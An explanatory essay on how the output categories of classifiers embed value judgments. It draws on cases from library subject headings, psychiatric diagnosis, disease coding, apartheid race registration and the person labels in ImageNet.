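# Value judgments in the output categories given to AI systems

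## Output categories and the choices built into them

Output categories are the answers an AI system can give. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A program that screens comments for a news site might label them "toxic" or "acceptable", and one in a hospital might sort patients into three grades of risk. Such a system can only choose from its list, so if the developers of a comment filter include no label for sarcasm, the filter cannot mark a comment as sarcastic.

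Someone chooses a system's output categories, usually before anyone trains a model, and evidence alone seldom settles which ones to include. The choice also depends on a judgment about what is good, right or important, which makes it value-laden. Some philosophers hold that any set of categories must be value-laden.

### How a classifier gets its answers

Most of these systems are supervised classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. Developers first fix the label set, the complete list of answers the classifier can give. Annotators, people whom the developers pay or recruit, then label each example in a collection. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the features of an example (such as the words of an email or the address it came from) with its label, and the resulting model can predict labels for new examples. Finally, a rule turns the prediction into an action,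 such as moving the email to a junk folder. Because *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a project that sorts web documents by subject and quality, fixes every category and label in advance, its developers can train a single unchanging classifier.

*Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, defines a classifier as a function f that takes the features X and produces a guess, Ŷ = f(X), of the true label Y. The classifier's accuracy is the probability that Ŷ equals Y. High accuracy therefore means that the guesses usually match the labels, but it doesn't show whether anyone should have wanted those labels.

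The target variable, Y, is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a much-cited law review article, distinguish it from the class labels, which divide the target's possible values into mutually exclusive categories. People roughly agree on both for spam but not for hiring, because personnel files don't record whether someone is a "good employee" and the employer has to choose something measurable instead. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, uses the example of "rarely late". Suppose that poorer staff live further from the office and so arrive late more often, and that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average. The label then puts people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, even if they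 do the rest of the job better than their colleagues and the model predicts lateness perfectly.

A taxonomy is a label set in which narrower categories sit under broader ones. A schema is the set of fixed fields and permitted values in a form or structured report. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of a schema in which a website will not create an account until the user picks "Male" or "Female".

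### From a concept to a label

Jacobs and Wallach take their account of how labels acquire meaning from the social sciences. A construct is the defined concept that a label or score is supposed to measure. Its operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into labels or numbers. Even height needs one, since somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. A researcher who used income as a stand-in would place a wealthy artist with low earnings near the bottom.

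The distinction between a construct and its operationalisation is useful because problems can arise in either. The British benefits system Universal Credit needed each claimant's monthly income, and nobody disputed what that meant. But the system added up the wages that arrived within a one-month window, so a claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. This was a faulty operationalisation of an agreed construct. The long argument over whether a fair system treats similar individuals alike or treats groups alike is different. It is usually conducted in formulas, but Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides mean different things by fairness and that their dispute is really about values. Treating it as a mathematical dispute shuts out the people whom the system will affect. They add that values also enter into operationalisation, so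 the line between the two kinds of dispute is not sharp.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a later version of this account to systems that generate text. They start from a broad idea, such as text that demeans social groups, and narrow it to an explicit definition, perhaps a list of linguistic patterns like comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They then build instruments (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules) and take measurements. In their view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. Those researchers still choose a meaning, but they do so within code and guidelines, where few outsiders can follow the choice.

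Real projects don't divide neatly into four stages. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report on six months of fieldwork at an American company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its project manager asked for leads of better "quality". Staff first defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. It then narrowed the task to predicting whether a score was above 500, a threshold suggested by market research and business lore. The data scientists could not do even that reliably, and the company halted the project.

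The meaning of "quality" changed during the project mainly because of the available data, the price of more data and the convenience of having two classes, without anyone debating the ethics of lending. A person with a credit score of 480 might still have reached a sympathetic dealer under the first definition, but might never reach one under the last. Passi and Barocas decline to call either version fairer, since a system that matched leads with dealers' past decisions would also preserve any prejudices in those decisions. This was one project at one company, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects there.

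### The choices in a label set

The most basic choice is what to include. A measure of demeaning text that covers women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, as in an example from Wallach and colleagues, will return zero for a paragraph that demeans only migrants.

Developers then have to decide where the boundaries between categories fall. Researchers who test whether a language model repeats its training data must set a minimum length for a repeated passage to count. A copied passage of 40 tokens (short chunks of text) counts if the minimum is 30 but not if it is 50, and that choice may determine the outcome of a privacy or copyright dispute.

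Coarse labels limit the comparisons anyone can make later. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a child-welfare tool that recorded race as White, Black or Other. An auditor could not tell from those records whether the tool treated Asian families differently from Native American families.

A set of output categories can allow one label per item or several. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training and testing image classifiers, gives each picture one of a thousand labels, although a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of the images its annotators checked deserve more than one label, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier, less exhaustive re-labelling efforts. Under the one-label rule, a classifier that correctly answers "mug"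 can be marked wrong. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes earlier work in which many supposed errors were correct answers marked wrong in this way.

The same problem arises with text. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme that allowed only one label for each sentence of a sales document. Five language models applied the written criteria, and 44.6% of the 1,951 sentences that fitted any persuasive category fitted two or more. A category counted if just one of the five models chose it, which is a low threshold, but the main overlaps remained under stricter rules. For example, a sentence describing software as both faster and more pleasant to use fits both performance and user experience. If only one label is allowed, someone has to decide whether speed or comfort matters more.

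The way categories are nested affects the totals that readers see in a summary. *ANCHOR* (2026), a taxonomy of the requirements that programmers give to AI coding agents, has 10 top-level, 34 mid-level and 78 bottom-level categories, so that users can diagnose faults at the lowest level and report totals at the highest. In a taxonomy of online comments, "friendly swearing" could go under "abuse" or "informal language". The choice would change the total reported for abuse without changing any of the bottom-level counts.

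The residual category, usually "other" or "none of these", takes what the named categories leave out. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators who re-labelled 625 ImageNet classes found that about 5% of the images matched no ImageNet label. *ATLAS* (2026), which presents a system for sorting software projects, treats such leftovers as a sign that the list is missing a category, and tries adding one before changing anything else. Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an interactive essay by Dylan Baker, shows that the use of "other" can also affect how a classifier is evaluated. In its example, a classifier makes some mistakes on a set of drawn shapes, and labellers sort the shapes into circles, triangles and rectangles to find out which kind it handles worst. The result depends on whether they force the odd, blob-like shapes into the nearest class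 or put them under "other", although the classifier's mistakes stay the same.

The remaining choice is what each label triggers. A researcher may use a "demeaning" label to count sentences, which does little harm. A company that uses the same label to block text may also block a person with a disability who asks a chatbot for help writing about insults they have received.

### One hundred comments

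Technical quality cannot determine these choices. For example, the owner of a hypothetical website with 100 comments is considering two classifiers, each perfect at its own task.

| Comments | Number | Flagged as "rude language" | Flagged as "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Insults | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Friendly swearing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 10 |

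Both classifiers are 100% accurate. The share of flags that are correct and the share of true cases caught are also 100% for both, so the owner cannot use any of these measures to choose between them. If the owner scores the threat classifier against the "rude language" labels, its accuracy drops to 60%, because it gets the threats and the plain comments right but misses the 40 comments that are rude without being threats. The rude-language classifier also drops to 60% when scored against the "threat" labels, and in both cases only the labels have changed, not the classifier.

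The two labels affect people differently. Suppose the site deletes whatever the classifier flags. With the label "rude language", 20 friends who swear at each other for fun lose their comments, while with "threat", the targets of 20 insults get no help. An owner might prefer a third label, "hostile", that covers threats and insults, and a perfect classifier for it would flag 30 comments. The owner could also ask for all four groups as separate labels. This keeps more information and is often the wiser design, but someone must still decide which of the four to delete.

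### Data, annotators and thresholds

People often attribute problems with output categories to something else, usually the data. Black and colleagues asked 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, to trace harms in areas such as lending and policing to their causes. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. Members of the team that chose organ transplants disagreed, apparently without noticing, about whether their model was meant to predict who *should* receive an organ or who *would*, which more data cannot settle.

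Unrepresentative data is a real fault, but it is separate from the choice of output categories. If police stop immigrants more often than others, arrest files will contain too many immigrants, and a model trained on those files will learn the distortion. A better sample would fix that, but it would not help in the example of the 100 comments, because the classifiers already handle every comment correctly and the owner's problem remains.

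Annotators can be prejudiced too. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own past admissions decisions as training examples. The staff who made those decisions had favoured men and applicants without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the pattern. The problem was that people had applied the category "admit" unfairly, not the category itself. Passi and Barocas point out that tests may fail to expose this, since test examples usually get their labels the same way as training examples.

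Disagreement among annotators is weaker evidence that the annotators are at fault than it seems. In the study by Rair and colleagues, the five language models used as annotators split three to two on the criterion "mandatory requirement" in 38.2% of the sentences where any of them applied it. The written instructions did not specify whether "mandatory" meant required by law, by contract or for the work itself, so each model had to supply an answer. Language models are an imperfect substitute for people here, but when five human experts labelled a subset of the sentences, they split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that overlapped most in the models' answers.

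Many classifiers compute a probability p that the label applies and flag the example when p exceeds a threshold, which can be set after the model is trained. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected harm of not flagging, p times the harm of a miss, exceeds the expected harm of flagging, (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. This holds whenever p is greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, the case that *Classification* derives. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/10.

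Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is also a value judgment, but it doesn't change the category. A perfect threat classifier gives the ten threats a probability of 1 and everything else 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 flags the same ten. An owner who wants to catch the insults has to change the label. The credit score of 500 in the car-loan project helped define a category, although it looks like a threshold, because it determined which people counted as good leads before any model had produced a probability.

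## Library headings, diagnoses and population registers

Librarians, doctors and civil servants sorted books, illnesses and people into fixed lists long before anyone trained a classifier. They faced the same choices that developers of a label set face. Some of their lists stayed in use for decades, long enough for historians to trace the effects on people.

### Homosexuality in the library catalogue

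The Library of Congress in Washington maintains two schemes that libraries around the world have adopted. Its subject headings are fixed terms that readers use to look up a topic, and its classification is a taxonomy that determines where each book is shelved.

*Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks* (Adler, 2015) traces how both schemes treated homosexuality, drawing largely on the Library's correspondence. The first printed classification, in 1910, placed homosexuality within "Abnormal sex relations" and gave *Psychopathia Sexualis*, a nineteenth-century psychiatrist's survey of sexual disorders, as an example of what belonged there. Until 1946, the subject headings had no term for homosexuality, and cataloguers used "Sexual perversion", even for authors such as Edward Carpenter who had written to reject that label. The new heading, "Homosexuality", still carried a cross-reference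 to "Sexual perversion".

As a young woman, Barbara Gittings, later a leading gay activist, looked for books about homosexuality under "perversion" and "abnormal", where the library listed them, and she recalled half believing the labels. Adler thinks such labels mattered most in small towns, where the library might be a gay reader's main source of information. She discusses the historian George Chauncey, who found that gay subcultures in places like New York had considerable freedom from medical categories. Recollections like Gittings's show that the headings could hurt readers, but not how many or how badly.

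Sanford Berman, an American cataloguer, took up the issue around 1969 while working in a Zambian library whose catalogue included "Kaffir", a slur for black South Africans. His book *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971) went through the Library's headings for groups of people and proposed a remedy for each. Berman argued that the term "perversion" marked homosexuality as worse than other kinds of relationship, and asked the Library to delete the cross-references between the two. The Task Force on Gay Liberation, part of the American Library Association, pressed for similar changes, and one of its members, Steve Wolf, wrote to the Library.

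C. Sumner Spalding, who helped run cataloguing at the Library, replied that its headings followed usage and did not set it, so they could "never be found in the vanguard of social change". Under this principle, which librarians call literary warrant, a heading needs support from published works. Adler answers that the Library chose which works counted. Its cataloguers took their terms for sexuality from psychiatry and passed over works by Carpenter and others on the Library's own shelves. Evidence of how psychiatrists and gay authors use a word cannot settle which of them a catalogue should follow.

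In 1972, the Library replaced "Sexual perversion" with "Sexual deviation", removed the cross-references to "Homosexuality" and stopped classifying homosexuality under deviation. The Library's principal subject cataloguer cited Berman's protests when explaining the changes, which is good evidence that the campaign had an effect.

But the books did not move. The Library had only removed an indentation in the printed list, so homosexuality now stood next to deviation instead of under it. In 1989 a reader at the University of Washington complained that books on gay men and lesbians stood beside books on child molestation. Mary K. D. Pietris, the Library's chief of subject cataloguing, called this "an accident of classification". The two subjects were neighbours because the 1910 list had grouped them as abnormal, though any single row of shelves does put some unrelated subjects side by side. *The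 Old and the Prudish* (2022) finds that this part of the classification has changed relatively little in over a century.

Berman's wider campaign did better. Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, checked Berman's 225 proposals against the headings in use in 2003. The Library had made 39% of the changes almost exactly as Berman asked and another 24% in part. It had dropped "Yellow peril" and changed "Mohammedans" to "Muslims". But a religious heading with no further label still tended to mean the Christian version. Some reviewers in the 1970s had thought the exercise misplaced. Seymour Lubetzky, a prominent theorist of cataloguing, accused Berman of attaching "some sinister political significance" to a technical question, and others replied that biased headings merely reflected biased books.

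A 1951 guide by David Haykin, then the Library's head of subject cataloguing, told cataloguers to choose the term that the reader would look for, which made it hard to treat the choice as purely technical. Marshall, in *LC labeling*, blamed the philosophy behind this guide for the Library's insensitivity towards minorities, and she later described its imagined reader as white, Christian, heterosexual and male. Hope Olson, a scholar of library classification, developed the point in *The Power to Name* (2002), arguing that a catalogue with one vocabulary for everyone has to assume a single public with the same needs, and that people outside that public become exceptions. Whoever chooses the names also affects what readers expect a book to be about.

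### The dispute over "Illegal aliens"

In 2014 students at Dartmouth College came across the heading "Illegal aliens" and began a campaign against it. The Library of Congress at first refused to change it. In March 2016 it agreed to replace "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". According to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016), this meant revising about 6,900 catalogue records.

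Representative Diane Black, a Tennessee Republican, then proposed a bill to bar the change, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. PBS's *GOP reinstates usage of ‘illegal alien’ in Library of Congress’ records* reports that Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee narrowly won a vote to keep the old term. Its defenders could point out that federal immigration law uses the word "alien". Congress eventually required the Library to publish its procedure for changing headings, and "Illegal aliens" stayed in the catalogue for five more years.

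In November 2021 the Library replaced "Illegal aliens" with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing". A critic quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings* (2021) saw a "progressive preference to control language". Many librarians were also unhappy, because the Library had kept the word "illegal" even though a committee of their association had recommended "Undocumented immigrants". Applying "illegal" to an act rather than a person is a real change, but "illegal", "unauthorized" and "undocumented" each still suggest a different view of what the person has done.

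Since 2017 the Library's manual has required proposed headings to use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology", without defining "neutral". *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals rejected from July 2005 to December 2024. The Library rejected "Water scarcity" in 2008 because the existing heading, "Water-supply", required no judgment about how much water there was. In 2024 it rejected "White flight", the movement of white residents out of areas where black people were moving in. It said that no existing heading combined migration with a social reason for it, and that starting with this one would conflict with neutrality. Cataloguers quickly found an existing heading that did combine them, "Amenity migration".

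A heading's place in the hierarchy can have the same effect as its wording. When cataloguers proposed "Blackface" as a narrower term under "Racism in popular culture", the Library accepted the heading but put it under "Impersonation". Bailund and colleagues conclude that the Library has used neutrality to hide prejudice, and they want equity to replace it as the standard. They do not compare rejection rates across subjects, so their examples are better evidence of inconsistent reasoning than of how often it happens. The Library would still have to make judgments under an equity standard, since somebody would have to decide which groups' preferences to follow.

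### Changes to the headings since 2025

The most disputed recent changes followed Donald Trump's order in early 2025 that federal agencies rename the Gulf of Mexico and the Alaskan mountain Denali. The Library proposed "America, Gulf of" and "McKinley, Mount (Alaska)". The list from the Library of Congress (2025) is dated 13 February and gives 18 February as the deadline for comments, though the usual comment period is three weeks. Violet Fox, a cataloguer at Northwestern University, reports in ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026) that nobody outside the Library heard of the list until the morning of the 18th.

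The Library allowed no comments on the next change. After Trump ordered agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America", the Library scheduled the new heading on 3 September 2026 and approved it on 11 September. It says it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, which is its normal practice. Fox replies that the Library's manual also directs cataloguers to other authorities, and that the Library already departs from the Board by using "Great Britain" for the United Kingdom. The proposal (Library of Congress, 2026) keeps "Lake Ontario" as a cross-reference, so a catalogue that uses cross-references can still direct readers who type the old name to the new heading.

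The Library of Congress has continued its ordinary revisions alongside this. A May 2026 list (Library of Congress, 2026) changes "African American History Month" to "Black History Month", and another (Library of Congress, 2026) changes "Chehalis Indians" to "Sts'ailes Indians". Outside libraries proposed both changes. But since January 2025 the Library has rejected the heading "Sexual minority high school students", suggesting that cataloguers could use the Homosaurus, a separate vocabulary for LGBTQ subjects.

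A library can refuse a heading, but doing so has drawbacks. In August 2026 the editor of the Online Books Page, a catalogue of free books, explained on the blog Everybody's Libraries why he would keep "Lake Ontario". He wants headings that readers will search for, that respect the people concerned and that match other libraries' headings. Matching usually outweighs the other two aims, because shared headings let libraries exchange records and readers search many collections at once. Few libraries could afford to maintain their own vocabulary. His software makes exceptions easier by converting between local and standard headings. It is in effect a crosswalk, a table that translates one scheme's categories into another's.

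### Homosexuality as a diagnosis

The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from its first edition in 1952. With homosexuality classified as a disorder, American immigration officials excluded gay foreigners on psychiatric grounds, and some doctors gave gay patients electric shocks to try to change their sexual orientation.

Some of the case against the diagnosis was empirical. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in treatment. Experts who did not know which men were gay rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. The sample was small and far from random, but earlier psychiatrists had mostly generalised from patients and prisoners. Activists also disrupted the association's meetings from 1970. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist,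 John Fryer, addressed its members in a mask as "Dr. Anonymous". His appearance was instrumental in what followed, according to the Wilcox Archives.

Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who helped draft the change, proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function socially. Many gay people met neither criterion. The association's trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents forced a 1974 referendum, in which 58% of voting members upheld the decision.

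The members were voting partly on what "disorder" should mean, which no test result could have settled. Critics have mocked the idea of settling a medical question by ballot, and some of the dispute was factual. Several opponents held that disturbed family relationships caused homosexuality, a claim that research could test. But Hooker's results could not establish that distress and impairment were the right criteria for a disorder. A psychiatrist who regarded heterosexuality as the healthy outcome of development could accept all her scores and still call homosexuality a disorder.

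The trustees replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people troubled by their attraction to the same sex. A later version of that diagnosis lasted until 1987. The World Health Organization kept homosexuality in its International Classification of Diseases (ICD) until member states approved a new edition in 1990.

In *Making Up People* (1986), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking used homosexuality as an example of how classifying people can change them. Experts describe a kind of person, and some people learn that the description applies to them. They may then adopt it, resist it or organise around it, which changes them until the description no longer fits and needs revision. Hacking later named this the looping effect. A man whom doctors call a homosexual may join a movement of homosexuals and argue with the doctors, whereas an electron does not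 behave differently because of what physicists call it. In *Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004), the philosopher Rachel Cooper accepts that people respond to labels but denies that this prevents a human category from being as real as a chemical one. Even on her view, a set of labels for people can go out of date partly because those people know about it.

### Leftover diseases

The ICD has to give every death a code, because countries compile their mortality statistics from it. It therefore relies heavily on residual categories, which are of two main types. In the tenth edition, code J15.8, "other bacterial pneumonia", covers cases in which the doctor identified a bacterium that the list does not name. Code J15.9, "bacterial pneumonia, unspecified", covers cases in which nobody recorded the bacterium. A single "other" code would hide whether the list or the doctor's information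 was incomplete, and these problems need different fixes.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the ICD in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), probably the best-known book on the social effects of classification. They treat residual categories as unavoidable, but also say that they hide rare, new or awkward cases. The lack of a category can have a similar effect. American statisticians had no separate code for deaths from HIV until 1987 and recorded them under immune deficiency and other illnesses, so anyone who wanted to count the epidemic's early deaths from death records had to reconstruct the total.

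Bowker and Star describe classifications as infrastructure, like pipes or railway gauges. Once forms, payments and statistics depend on a scheme, its users stop noticing it and it becomes hard to change. For example, when cataloguers asked in 2020 to replace the heading "Juvenile delinquents" with "Juvenile prisoners", the Library answered that re-examining all the existing records would be "practically impossible". Developers of later systems can also carry over old choices, as ImageNet's did when they took their labels from an existing word list.

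Stability also makes the ICD useful. Doctors in Peru and Poland can disagree about how best to classify lung disease, but if each country used its own categories, nobody could tell whether one had more pneumonia or just a broader definition of it. Every revision fixes some categories but causes a break in the figures, so statistical offices often code a sample of deaths under both the old and new editions to estimate the size of the break.

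### Race classification under apartheid

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required the government to assign every resident to a race. Its three main categories were White, Native (later Bantu, then Black) and Coloured. A White person was someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless they were generally accepted as Coloured. A Native was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa". Coloured meant everyone else, a large population that the government split into seven groups in 1959, including Indian, Chinese, Malay and another catch-all, "Other Coloured".

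Deborah Posel shows in *Race as Common Sense* (2001) that the vagueness was deliberate. Lawmakers knew that ancestry was hard to document and that many families who passed as white had mixed descent, so they relied on what officials and neighbours took to be obvious. When people disagreed, officials and appeal boards looked at skin, hair and facial features, and asked about friends, habits and home districts. In the pencil test, which the Act did not mention, an official pushed a pencil into a person's hair and treated the person as white if the pencil fell out.

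The reasoning was partly circular. Being accepted as white depended on living and mixing with white people, but under other laws a person's registered category determined where they could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. A change of category could therefore make a home or a marriage illegal. Parents, children and siblings sometimes received different classifications, and some people who obtained a "higher" one cut off their relatives to protect it. In the 1980s the government was still reclassifying hundreds of people a year.

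Sandra Laing, born in 1955 to two white parents, had darker skin and curlier hair than the rest of her family. Her school expelled her when she was ten, and the government reclassified her as Coloured. Her father fought the decision. In 1967 Parliament gave descent more weight in the definition of "white", and officials made her White again, though nothing about her had changed except the definition applied to her. White society still shunned her. As a teenager she left with a black man, and her parents broke off contact. She then sought to be reclassified as Coloured so that she could live legally with her partner and their children.

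Bowker and Star, who discuss Laing's case, use the term torque for the twisting of a person's life when its course diverges from that of their official category. Most people whose category suits them do not feel it, which helps to explain how officials could regard the scheme as common sense. Torque can occur without a false entry in the register. Laing's papers were correct under the law each time, and a more consistent pencil test would not have helped her.

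Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, but South Africa continued to record race. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to report on their workforces by race and to improve the representation of black people, whom it defines as Africans, Coloureds and Indians. Some South African scholars object that this preserves apartheid's categories. The government argues that nobody can show that a firm still favours white applicants without knowing who is white. The auditor of the child-welfare tool faced the same difficulty. The 1998 Act also did not mention Chinese South Africans, whom apartheid officials had classed as a subgroup of Coloured, and employers treated them as ineligible. In 2008 their association won a court ruling that they counted as black under the 1998 Act.

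## ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet's developers took its labels from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s, and presented the first version of the collection in 2009. The full collection grew to about 14.2 million photographs under 21,841 labels, though researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a subset with a thousand labels. In the full collection, 2,832 labels described people. Most were ordinary words like "nurse" and "skier", but they also included "loser", "debtor", "kleptomaniac" and "bad person".

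### From dictionary to label set

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet got its labels for people. Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei, two of ImageNet's creators, co-wrote the paper. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "auto" and "car", and arranges the groups in a taxonomy in which a coffee table is a kind of table. ImageNet's developers set out to illustrate English nouns on a large scale and used WordNet's groups as their labels. They removed any group whose definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but many insults had no such warning.

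The developers then typed each term into several image search engines, in several languages, to collect photographs. Only about a tenth of the results were correct, so they hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. An annotator saw a term, its definition and a batch of photographs, and clicked on every photograph that contained what the term named. The developers kept a photograph if enough annotators agreed.

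None of these steps required anyone to ask whether a word should be applied to a person. A dictionary has to include "loser" because English speakers use it. The annotators had no way to reject a word, so they could object to "kleptomaniac" only by selecting no photographs and hoping that the others did the same. The procedure works well for Burmese cats, where the label only has to match the photograph. With people, a photograph cannot show that someone is a "loser", and even when a label is correct, that may be a poor reason to apply it.

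Annotators could still approve photographs that offered little support for the label. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains something, and search engines favour the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and if annotators accept those pictures, the stereotype becomes part of the training data.

### Crawford and Paglen's critique

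The person labels got little public attention until September 2019, when the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen analysed them in *Excavating AI*, an essay that accompanied an exhibition in Milan. The essay examines the taxonomy, the individual classes and the labelled photographs. The taxonomy divided adult bodies into male and female only, and put "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this with how the Library of Congress used to shelve books on homosexuality.

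ImageNet's classes for people included both descriptions, such as "trumpeter", and judgments, such as "loser", without distinguishing between them. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate classes, although a person's face doesn't show academic rank. A photograph of a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob".

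Faults at each level need different repairs. Moving "hermaphrodite" to a better place in the taxonomy would not correct the label "loser" on the photograph of the child in sunglasses. Correcting that label would still leave "loser" as a category that could be applied to other photographs.

To show the public what a model learns from such labels, Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, a website running a classifier they had trained only on the person classes. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the software looked for a face and the classifier labelled it. Crawford and Paglen said that the offensive results were "by design". Roulette is good evidence of what these labels can do to a classifier, but much weaker evidence about products in use at the time, because it could return only person labels and, as Crawford and Paglen acknowledge, researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise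 objects.

The thousand-label subset has only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and ballplayer, though Crawford and Paglen write that it has none. A model trained only on that subset could not have learned the label "loser".

The most detailed published criticism of Crawford and Paglen comes from Michael Lyons, who helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. They had used JAFFE to introduce their method, reading its labels, such as "happiness" and "fear", as a claim that a face reveals what a person feels. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) replied that his team had made no such claim. The photographs were for testing a mathematical model of how people perceive expressions, and the labels recorded the expression each volunteer had been asked to pose. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, adds that 60 observers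 rated the pictures on six expression words, and that a file supplied with the pictures warned that expressions are always mixtures. He also objects that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the women's faces without their consent while criticising others for much the same thing.

Lyons discloses that he has a stake in the dispute, and he does not defend ImageNet's person labels, which he calls "bizarre and demeaning". But his objection exposes a weakness in the method. The word "fear" on a photograph can be a claim about someone's feelings or a note of what the photographer requested, and readers cannot tell which from the list of labels without the documentation. Later use also matters, because other researchers trained expression classifiers on JAFFE, as Lyons acknowledges.

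Crawford and Paglen also concluded more generally that training data cannot have a neutral basis, a claim some philosophers dispute. They warned that deleting offensive terms would not be an easy fix.

### The repair and its own judgments

Yang and colleagues had been working on a repair since autumn 2018 and submitted their paper a month before *Excavating AI* appeared. They filtered the person labels by whether each was offensive and whether a picture could show what it described.

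| Outcome | Labels | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

For the first filter, 12 graduate students in the researchers' department marked each label as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity were offensive. Sensitive labels were those that might offend if applied inappropriately, and the instructions listed nationality, politics, religion, sex and sexual orientation, along with words people would not want applied to themselves. Students were told to choose sensitive or offensive if they were unsure. The researchers planned to remove both kinds from ImageNet, which would leave 1,239 labels for people.

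This rule put "Zen Buddhist" and "orphan" on the same removal list as racial slurs. There is a good case for it, because a photograph seldom shows what someone believes or whom they love, and a system that guesses could expose people to harm. That is an objection to guessing rather than to the words, which many people use proudly about themselves. Removal also means that someone building a tool to find pictures of Buddhist life would get no help from the filtered labels. The gay activists who lobbied the Library of Congress wanted better headings so that readers could find books, and having no heading would not have helped them. The case for removal is stronger with ImageNet than with library headings because the people in its photographs had not agreed to any label.

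The students' results were not entirely consistent. The instructions gave "Woman" as an example of a sensitive label, yet the students marked "mother" as safe. They also marked "theist" as unsafe and "vegetarian" as safe. The instruction to reject doubtful labels rested on a judgment that keeping a slur is a worse error than removing a harmless word. Yang and colleagues say that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. They planned to let the public report more unsafe labels, but did not describe a way to argue for restoring one that had been removed.

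For the second filter, online annotators rated how easily each remaining label brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers advised against training models on labels that scored below 4. This cutoff excluded "bookworm", which scored 3.77, but not "rock star", which scored 4.86.

The ratings measured how easily people could imagine a label, although they were meant to measure whether a photograph can show that it applies. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5.0, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women and girls. Yang and colleagues suggest that annotators thought of their own daughters. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 against 3.36 for "peasant", probably because few annotators knew the word.

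The researchers also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe labels to see whether labels that were easier to picture were also easier to recognise. They were, but not by much. Accuracy was 63.8% for labels scoring at least 4 and 53.0% for the rest. One exception was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which scored only 2.5 although the classifier got 89% of its pictures right. The search engines had supplied pictures of ancient artefacts, some with no person in them. These were easy to tell apart from photographs of modern people, so the high accuracy was not evidence that the classifier could recognise an ancient person.

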